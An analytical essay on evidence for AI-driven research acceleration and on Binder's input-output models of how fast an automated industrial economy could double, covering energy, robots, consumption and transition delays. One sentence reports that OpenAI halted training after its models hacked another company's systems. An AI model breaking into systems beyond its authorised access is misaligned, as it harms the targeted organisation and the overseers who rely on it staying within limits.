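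Direct estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. But people judge their own productivity gains badly. In a controlled trial in 2025, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Today's systems are much more capable, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but self-reports remain weak evidence.

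Even a true fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't quadruple the pace of AI progress, because research also needs chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a fourfold speed-up makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. Much of the disagreement about whether an explosion has begun is over how much faster labour speeds up progress, which nobody has measured.

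Cunningham and colleagues tried to test the whole loop. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and asked how much each extra point would have to increase research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

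They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, estimates of AI's help with engineering were not clearly above zero. Spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over those 16 points gives about 9% per point. They regard even that as an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

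The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over 16 points, which hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the gain per point would have been right at the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% average. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers reviewed the possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

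Anthropic's safety assessment supports the view that no explosion was under way by the summer. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and found that it didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it is consistent with the absence of full autonomy in the September index. An AI can still speed up research a good deal without replacing the people who do it.

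Progress hasn't slowed as a plateau would require. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This acceleration is poor evidence for the software loop, because it began ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent. It coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer, and with more training by trial and error. Evidently, new methods can speed up AI progress even when AI doesn't invent them.

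Chan and colleagues bring together much of this evidence. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that the gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it, and that policymakers should prepare for one. Their involvement shows that leading researchers, including some inside the companies, take the possibility seriously, but it adds little evidence about r, because the paper relies on existing estimates and describes them as preliminary. The paper also allows that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general.

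### Telling a plateau from a pause

A plateau would persist even if companies kept adding chips, researchers and experiments. In a pause, progress stops because something is missing and resumes once it arrives. The two could look the same for years.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which current trends stall, either because the growth curves flatten naturally or because energy and chips run short. The company considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. Natural flattening could produce a plateau. A chip shortage would produce a pause, however long, because new factories could end it. A decision to stop would also produce a pause, and the resulting gap in progress would not be evidence about the limits of AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports one such decision, in which OpenAI halted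 some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Test scores can give a false impression of a plateau. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI must reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Scores on it can't rise much further, even if AI keeps improving. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. A useful test for a plateau must allow scores well above the best human's, as a set of unsolved mathematical problems does.

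A better sign would be the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount kept falling while the best models failed to improve, software would still be advancing, and a shortage of chips would be the likely cause of the stall. If it stopped falling at several companies using different methods, despite growing research effort, a plateau would be more plausible. Six months of this wouldn't prove much, since a company might complete only two major training runs in that time.

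The clearest evidence would come after AI had taken over all the research. If each doubling of software quality then took longer than the last, despite a growing supply of chips and no shortage of data, r would be below 1 and the software loop would be fading. Slower progress before full automation is harder to interpret, because people might still be slowing the work.

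## How fast industry could copy itself with human-level AI and today's methods

If AI stalls near the human level, it could still run factories that build more factories. How fast the factories multiplied would depend on how much steel, machinery and energy it takes to make more of all three. Governments already collect most of the figures needed to calculate this.

### What industries buy from each other

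An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. In Binder's example, aluminium smelters might buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers would buy aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) turns the answers into tables. The work takes so long that the newest tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

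The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything it makes, now called the von Neumann growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates this rate for the United States from the 2017 tables, assuming that machines do all the work and production methods otherwise stay the same.

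### The growth rate of a one-product economy

Everything an economy makes in a year has to go somewhere. Producers use up part of it as inputs, part replaces worn-out equipment, part becomes new equipment, and people consume the rest. For an economy that makes a single all-purpose product and doesn't trade, this material balance is

x = ax + dx + kgx + c

Here x is yearly output and c is consumption. Each unit of output uses up a units as inputs and d units to replace worn-out equipment, and it needs a stock of k units of equipment. To grow at the rate g, the economy must add gx units of yearly capacity, which takes kgx units of new equipment. If nobody consumes anything, c is zero, and the growth rate is

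g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose a is 0.5, d is 0.05 and k is 0.6. Out of every $100 of output, $50 goes on inputs and $5 on replacements, which leaves $45 for new equipment. Each dollar of yearly output needs 60 cents' worth of equipment, so $45 buys enough to make another $75 a year. Output therefore grows at a rate of 0.75 a year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.75 years, or 11 months.

Workers don't appear in the formula, because machines do all the work.

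The formula also shows that growth depends heavily on working hours. If the same machines run twice as many hours, each unit of output needs half as much equipment, so k falls to 0.3 and growth doubles to 1.5 a year. The inputs each unit uses up stay the same, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs.

### Why many industries must grow together

A real economy can't turn surplus shoes into lathes, so it also has to make its products in the right proportions. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Building a machine takes half a tonne of steel, and each machine can make either a tonne of steel or one new machine per year.

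If 100 of the economy's 150 machines make machines and 50 make steel, there is just enough steel, and the 100 new machines built in a year increase the stock by two-thirds. If the machines are split evenly, 75 make machines and the other 75 make twice as much steel as needed, so the stock grows by only half.

The calculation therefore has to find the growth rate and the best mix of industries at the same time. With 398 industries, the numbers a, d and k become large tables, A, D and B, and x becomes a list of outputs:

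(I − A − D)x = gBx

I is the table that leaves a list unchanged. For almost any list x, the 398 lines of this equation give different values of g, so some industries run short while others build up surpluses. A value of g that satisfies every line at once is an eigenvalue, and the list that goes with it is an eigenvector. Only one eigenvalue has an eigenvector in which every industry's output is positive. That eigenvalue is the von Neumann growth rate, and its eigenvector is the mix of industries that can sustain it.

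The mix of output that grows fastest is very different from that of the present American economy. Construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods and services mostly disappear. Today's economy would need several years to approach this mix, so the growth rates below describe industry after that change.

### Binder's results for the United States

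Binder starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time. He repeats the calculation for four levels of factory use, because many American factories are idle at night and at weekends.

| Costs included so far | Plants run as now | Full capacity on existing shifts | Wartime staffing | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
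| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The entries are annual growth rates. Wartime staffing means running around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, cooling and tool changes. The last column allows no stops, so no real industry could quite reach it. Binder expects an economy of robots to fall between the two.

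With free labour, output doubles in 1.1 years at today's level of plant use and in six months if plants never stop. These rates assume that machines wear out at the same rate however heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the wartime rate would fall by only about 0.025, and the rate in the last column by 0.09.

### Paying for robots and computing

Labour costs money. Binder again assumes a $30,000 robot body, which does the physical work of about four full-time employees because it works almost all the time. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, along with the AI that replaces office staff.

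For the computing, Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips performs about 30 times as many and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Because it can run around the clock, it would replace about 130 people. If each of them cost $70,000 a year, the server would pay for itself in 17 days, longer than the week Binder gives.

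These costs reduce the growth rate at wartime staffing only from 0.85 to 0.79. By Binder's own calculation, costs ten times higher would reduce the rate to 0.46 and raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. This contradicts his claim in a later essay that even a tenfold increase wouldn't significantly affect growth.

In the one-product economy, growth depends on how much it costs to replace workers. On Binder's figures, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes at most 15 cents' worth of robots and servers. If wages make up 30% of the cost of output, that adds 4.5 cents to the 60 cents of equipment needed for each dollar of output, and growth falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If the robots and servers cost ten times as much, they add 45 cents, three-quarters as much as all the other equipment, and growth falls to 0.43.

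The higher cost is realistic. Binder estimates that humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though he expects mass production to bring the price below $100,000. The cost of computing is even less certain, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. But Binder points out that a humanoid is often a wasteful way to automate a job. For example, a delivery firm would do better to buy a self-driving van than a robot driver.

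### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

Rapid growth would also force miners to use worse deposits. Copper is the bulk metal most likely to be a problem. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. By then the poorest ore being mined would contain about 0.37% copper, and mining a tonne of copper from it would take 1.4 times as much equipment as it does now. In an economy ten times today's size, that ore would contain about 0.15% copper and require 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as now. Once the grade falls to somewhere around 0.1%, the remaining copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting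 it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

But most of the metal in a fast-growing economy is steel, and iron is much easier to find. Even an economy ten times larger would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of iron. Binder estimates that worse ores would together reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings, and by even less if manufacturers switched to cheaper materials. That seems small enough to ignore in a forecast.

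Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling it would take 700 to 1,000 billion, because machines would also burn oil while the work went on. The next doubling would need about twice as much, so oil would run out partway through it.

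Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the present size, and coal could support a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. An industry growing to cover a planet would therefore have to run mostly on other energy sources, probably within its first three or four doublings.

### Growth on solar or nuclear power

Binder replaces the whole power supply with one source at a time and converts vehicles, furnaces and other fuel-burning equipment to electricity. He uses cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and assumes wartime staffing. Today's mostly fossil-fuel mix gives a growth rate of 0.79 on the same basis.

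| Year of cost estimate | Nuclear | Wind | Solar without storage | Solar with four hours of batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 2035 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

At 2030 costs, industry would double in about 18 months on solar power with batteries and in about 17 months on nuclear power. At 2023 solar equipment costs, which better fit the assumption of unchanging technology, doubling would take 22 months. Power supply slows growth because it needs far more capital than most industries. Today's power plants and grids use $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and renewable sources need more.

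Even the solar figures are probably too favourable, because four hours of batteries won't keep a steelworks running overnight. Without new energy technology, an all-solar economy would need either a very large stock of batteries or factories that run only in daylight, which would lose much of the benefit of continuous operation.

These results cast doubt on the third row of Binder's main table. He doubles the capital that mining and fossil fuel production need, to represent both poorer ores and the move to renewable power. This lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. His own model of a solar economy gives 0.45 at 2030 costs, so the rows below the third describe an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel.

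### Waiting for factories

A half-built factory makes nothing, but it already contains steel and machinery that could have been producing more steel and machinery elsewhere. The faster the economy grows, the more this delay costs. If all equipment enters service L years after the economy makes it, the equation for the one-product economy becomes

g = (1 − a − d) / k × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a delay reduces growth less when the economy is growing more slowly. A six-month delay cuts growth from 0.75 to about 0.57 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to nearly 15.

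Delays also reduce the gain from every other improvement. Halving the equipment the one-product economy needs would double its growth rate if there were no delay, but with a six-month delay the rate would rise by only about two-thirds, to 0.94.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to three to six months.

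With his assumed delays, growth at wartime staffing falls from 0.70 to 0.59, a doubling in 1.2 years. In the one-product formula, an average delay of about three and a half months produces the same fall. That delay lowers the solar economy's growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40, a doubling in about 21 months. The 0.40 rate is a better guide than 0.59 once cheap oil has run out.

### How much people consume

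So far the economy has reinvested everything it makes. Economists often model the choice between consuming and investing with a formula named after Frank Ramsey. In this setting it gives a growth rate of

(g − ρ) / η

Here g is the von Neumann rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A high η slows growth, because people who expect to be far richer next year see little reason to consume less now. A ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5 reproduce the last row of Binder's table, where growth at wartime staffing falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and output doubles every 2.2 years.

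The doubling time depends heavily on η. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and the mean in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. With ρ unchanged, the doubling time would be 1.4 years if η were 1 and 2.8 years if η were 2. For the solar economy, with its rate of 0.40, Binder's apparent choices give a doubling time of about 3.5 years.

Binder's essay gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies a growth rate of 0.83 per year if all output were reinvested, a figure that leaves out construction delays. With a rate of 0.59 instead, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of 28 months.

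Binder expects competition to raise reinvestment. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industry of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect high investment during an arms race, but a weaker one where governments cooperate or voters want the benefits soon. If people consumed four-fifths of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment, an economy that could grow at 0.59 a year with full reinvestment would take almost six years to double.

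### Redesigning production for robots

Engineers designed today's factories for human workers, who are expensive, need somewhere to sit and can't work all night. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, in which Binder lets production methods change, examines how much faster industry could grow without new inventions. It starts from a growth rate of 0.68, which accounts for robots and construction delays but not for costlier mining or energy.

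Removing what only human workers need raises the rate to 0.88. Most of the saving comes from offices, and some from payroll departments, drivers' cabs and similar overheads. Binder is justifiably more confident about this step than about the others, because it only requires firms to stop paying for things they no longer use.

Better management would add a little. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error.

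Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could speed up growth further. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If industry doubles every year, the machine will be a negligible part of the capital stock long before it wears out, so a flimsier one that costs less is the better buy. The possible savings are hard to estimate, and Binder's upper limits for each kind of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

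In Binder's model, robots and computing cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so firms could also save money by using more labour and fewer expensive, specialised machines. All four changes together raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Old factories offer some evidence that this last change is possible. Binder finds from American tables that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised capital per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be an attractive investment if robots did the work, though it is a poor one at human wages.

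Binder therefore lets his model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 products he can compare across at least some of those years. When he compares only the products measured in physical units, such as tonnes of steel, and removes the human overheads, growth reaches 1.12 a year. When he uses the full set of products and also assumes better management and cheaper equipment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

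That range leaves out consumption, resource depletion and the switch to clean power. If solar power slowed the redesigned economy in the same proportion as the original one, and people consumed as in Binder's main table, output would double every 12 to 27 months. Redesign would then roughly offset the slowdowns that the faster figures leave out.

### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note, get a doubling time of about a year from two shorter calculations. One compares the physical capital that American manufacturers own with the value they add each year, which is their sales minus what they buy from other firms. In 2022 they owned $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. At that pace, they would need 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1, years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

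The note gives both amounts in billions and inverts its formula, but the division is right. Commerce Department figures in Opportimes (2026) put manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.65 trillion, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices. The capital figure is about a fifth of the $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment that Binder counts for the whole economy. That share makes the figure plausible, but the two numbers cover different years, so this is only a rough check.

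These numbers imply a doubling time of less than two years, because new equipment starts producing before the doubling is complete. A growth rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. If about 8% of the equipment wore out each year, as in the one-product economy, the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years. Davidson and Hadshar then argue that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of robots. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

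The ratio covers only part of the supply chain. According to NIST, manufacturing accounts for 11.4% of American GDP directly, but about 24% once its purchases from other industries, which input-output tables record, are included. More than half of the value in manufactured goods therefore comes from suppliers such as mines, power companies and hauliers, whose capital would also have to double.

The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. The robot works three times as many hours as a manual worker, at twice the average pace, so it does six times as much work. Since a manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, the robot produces about $240,000 of value a year and pays for itself in five months.

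However, a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, their makers must pay for a new set of factories every year, which makes the factory part of the cost ten times higher. Davidson and Hadshar think this raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and that cheap AI engineering might bring it back down to about one. They trust this method less than the other.

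They thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added, so the two results aren't independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also put initial doubling times at about one year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### How far to trust the method

Binder's figures are maximum rates, not forecasts. A forum user who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes that investors build every industry in the right proportion, that they never build unneeded factories, and that people allow the expansion.

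The model's results are probably too low because it assumes fixed production methods. It leaves out that real manufacturers switch from copper to aluminium when copper becomes expensive, and that they learn from experience.

Sorting the economy into industries by dollar value creates errors that are harder to judge, because it averages unlike products. The tables distinguish 398 industries, but the BEA reports capital for only about 70, so for a chip factory Binder's model uses the average capital figures of a much broader group. The model could therefore leave out a scarce machine that a few essential products depend on. Prices themselves don't matter much, since the growth rate would be unchanged if steel cost twice as much but factories used the same number of tonnes.

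Averaging also lowers the result. With 45 industries instead of 398, and a different source for capital data, the American free-labour rate is 0.54 instead of 0.61. Binder uses this coarser version to compare 18 wealthy countries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France reaches 0.68. Britain and Ireland come out higher still, but he excludes them because their data are faulty. The similarity of the rest suggests the result isn't peculiar to American industry, though the comparison leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

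The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, though the country imports many of its machines and chips. This assumption matters little for the world as a whole, which has nobody to trade with, but a great deal for a country that tries to expand alone, because it would first have to build the industries it lacks.

The age of the data is a smaller worry. If the growth rate kept falling after 2017 as it had since 1947, newer tables would give a rate perhaps a tenth lower, but the older methods would still be available.

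Binder claims that no combination of resource limits and construction delays could slow a fully automated economy to the few per cent a year that most economists expect. Combining his pessimistic cases gives a rough test of this. Running plants only as much as today, with robots and computing at ten times the assumed cost, gives a growth rate of 0.33 a year. Solar power with batteries would lower that to about 0.19 if it cut growth by the same proportion as before, and construction delays would lower it further, to 0.18. If people then consumed half the remaining output, industry would grow at about 9% a year and double in a little under eight years.

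## Delays between human-level AI and a self-reproducing economy

The growth rates Binder calculates apply to an economy that already makes machines, metals and buildings in the right proportions. The American economy today makes far too little machinery for that, and much of its output is goods and services that factories can't use. As soon as human-level AI arrived, investors could order far more robots and machine tools than manufacturers could deliver.

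### Rebuilding the economy for growth

A simple model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that the delay would last years, not decades. Each year investors put a fraction f of today's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. If a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the economy's total output doubles after

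T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

years. Americans invest about 13% of GDP in physical capital, which is a rough upper limit for f, and at that level T is about five years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, T is still only about twelve years, because the automated sector's own growth does most of the work.

In this model, the new sector can buy whatever it needs, however scarce. Binder's full model instead limits each of 71 industries to what its equipment can produce. An imaginary planner chooses which plants to run and what to build, aiming to make the economy as large as possible by a set date, in the mix of industries that grows fastest. The exact goal matters little, because even a planner who wanted only shoes would do best to expand industry as a whole first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

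The planner keeps consumption and net exports at today's levels, so living standards don't fall. Machines do all the work from the first day, using today's methods.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy production takes longest to double because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital, so Binder uses it to measure the size of the economy. If plants work around the clock and new ones start producing immediately, energy production doubles in 2.4 years and reaches eight times its present level in 4.9 years. If plants keep today's hours, it doubles in 4.3 years and reaches eight times its present level in 7.7 years.

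In this version of the model, the maximum growth rates are 0.71 a year around the clock and 0.53 at today's hours. An economy that grew at those rates from the start would reach eight times its initial size in 2.9 or 3.9 years. Starting from today's economy therefore adds about two years around the clock and nearly four at today's hours.

Construction delays and consumption add more time. The table shows how many years it takes for energy production to double and then quadruple if plants run around the clock.

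| Share of output reinvested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| At most 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| At most 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Every entry for the first doubling is at least two years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Demolishing shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

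In his later article, Binder estimates that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years and the second two more. This estimate matches the middle of the table but depends on round-the-clock work. At today's working hours, the first doubling would take more than four years even if construction were instantaneous.

Electricity generation that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, and utilities have no experience with growth near that rate. *The Rise of AI* describes hundreds of planned data centres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts from a power industry that is used to little or no growth and is short of workers and parts. Human-level AI would ease the shortage of workers, and Binder's model already accounts, at least roughly, for problems like the shortage of parts. But the model leaves out permits and grid rules.

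Unlike real investors, the planner also knows exactly where the economy is heading. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that could sustain a large stock of AI capital once it had one. In this model, investors who price that capital rationally from today's low level never build enough to reach the larger stock, so the transition needs a period of optimism. If that is right, the build-out could begin late or stall after a crash, although factories built during a boom would remain after share prices fell. Binder, however, expects much of the shift towards automation and capital goods to happen before human-level AI arrives, which would shorten the delay.

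### AI-directed human labour

People could do much of the early work. In the first stage that Forethought describes, manual workers wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch each job and advise them. AI also redesigns how factories run and coordinates large projects. This stage could start while robots were still scarce, because it doesn't need them.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise about tenfold. They assume that better direction doubles workers' productivity, better management triples firms' productivity, and the number of manual workers doubles as office staff lose their jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down.

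The factor for workers comes from studies of how much performance varies within a firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If performance is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above would produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's equipment. This gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average.

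According to a commenter on Forethought's note, the researcher David Manheim objected that worker quality has a fat-tailed distribution. The best workers would then be many times better than average, and a tenfold estimate could be far too low. The note itself cites a study that gives this some support. The study measured performance in dollars and found that workers one, two and three standard deviations up were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median.

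The objection is probably right about some jobs, but it matters less for manual work. A salesperson can win a contract 25 times the usual size, but no bricklayer lays bricks 25 times as fast as the median. AI can also teach workers only the part of a skill that instructions can convey, which excludes strength and dexterity gained through practice.

Equipment is a bigger problem for the tenfold estimate. Binder's growth rates imply that running American plants around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, would raise output about 1.4-fold. If every plant also matched one at the 90th percentile, output would rise another 50%, for a total gain of about 2.1-fold. Going much further would take new machines, which the economy lacks. Davidson and Hadshar themselves call a sixfold gain from better workers and firms "aggressive" in their estimate of how fast robots could multiply.

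Even doubling output would help a lot if the increase came in the right industries. The machinery industry is small enough that former office staff could expand its workforce several times over. Binder expects something like this, with more people crowding into factories while the boom lasts. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machines and builders. The increase in output would also depend on whether workers accepted constant monitoring, which Davidson and Hadshar concede could take away some of people's freedom.

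### Robots in 2026

Small humanoid robots are getting cheap. Unitree, a Chinese company, charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1, according to Binder, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell the adult-sized Optimus for $20,000. These figures don't establish Binder's assumption that $30,000 will buy a robot that can replace a worker, because the first is for a child-sized machine and the second is only a target. But the parts resemble those of a car, so a price in the tens of thousands of dollars seems reasonable if the robots are produced in car-industry volumes.

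Robot production has much further to go. In Forethought's May 2025 count, the most numerous humanoid was SoftBank's Pepper, a companion robot, with about 27,000 ever made. Newer general-purpose models such as Tesla's were far rarer. In Binder's transition model, the robot population passes 20 million in about four years. Reaching that number from 100,000, a generous count for 2025, would take 7.6 doublings, or about one every six months.

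Binder checks his figures against an Epoch AI study of the supply chain for humanoid parts. The study found that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that established kinds of robot have doubled in number every 10 to 16 months. The model's six-month doubling time is much shorter, so its early years probably require other manufacturers to convert their plants. But not all of Binder's robots would be humanoids, and many jobs need only an arm on a wheeled base.

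Binder reports that current robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can run robot arms and fly drones. These examples show that robots can do these tasks, but a factory manager also needs to know how often they fail. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

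Unreliable robots are mainly a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later, because its definition includes controlling robots. Once AI could control them, the delay would depend on the hardware, and Binder is persuasive on that point. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so a patient controller can evidently do a lot with a crude hand.

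### Tasks that still need people

The blog Planned Obsolescence suggests measuring automation by how much output a sector would lose if all its people disappeared. Today every major sector would lose 100%, since even the best machinery stops without operators. The blog uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can keep a sector going on their own, however badly. Its author expects AI research to reach that point well before the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on.

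Binder responds to the worry about tasks AI cannot yet do by arguing that people can do them. If one task in 20 could not yet be automated, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, which would still allow 20-fold growth. He thinks AI will probably have learned the last task by then.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a model that makes this more precise. If machines can do a share b of all tasks and capital is unlimited, output can reach at most

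(1 − b)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

times what the same people would produce if they did every task themselves. The number ρ is negative and measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, the exponent is −1, and automating 95% of tasks gives Binder's factor of 20. If ρ is −1, the exponent is −2 and the limit is 400.

Covering the Earth's land with solar panels would take about a 333-fold increase in power. If output had to grow by the same factor, people could still do one task in 18 in the milder case, but only one in 333 in the strict one. Binder's answer therefore holds for only about the first four doublings, after which his argument depends on AI taking over nearly all tasks. His argument also assumes people can retrain quickly. A task that takes ten years to learn could delay growth long before the 20-fold limit.

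*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people would keep some jobs even if AI did them better. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI as candidates. But building machines doesn't require jobs like childcare. In another model they describe, machines can build machines without help, while consumer goods still need human labour. The stock of machines then grows at a constant rate, and consumption grows at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the fraction were a third, the stock of machines could grow at 60% a year and consumption at 20%.

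Oversight differs from the other jobs on that list because it can be part of industrial production. If a person had to approve every factory design, the supply of qualified reviewers would limit how many factories AI could build.

### Inputs that nobody can copy

Growth models often include something in fixed supply, such as land. If production requires it and nothing can replace it, growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, since less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and that share isn't noticeably rising. They prefer a model in which land slows growth without stopping it. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. With a share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year and doubles every three and a half years.

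That is much slower than Binder's rates, but the economy would take a long time to slow that far. With a 5% land share and no new technology, each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital by only 3.4%. After ten doublings the fall is 29%, so a doubling that took one year at the start would take about 1.4 years. Hanson's model, which section one described, in effect assigns a 23% share to inputs that nobody can copy. Ten doublings would then cut output per unit of capital by 80%, which is why copying alone has so little effect in that model.

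The share can also change. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses research on Britain's Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. That growth should have made land scarcer and more expensive, but rents stayed almost flat, apparently because coal replaced wood and other products of the land. This shows that an economy can escape its dependence on a scarce input, though Britain happened to have plenty of coal.

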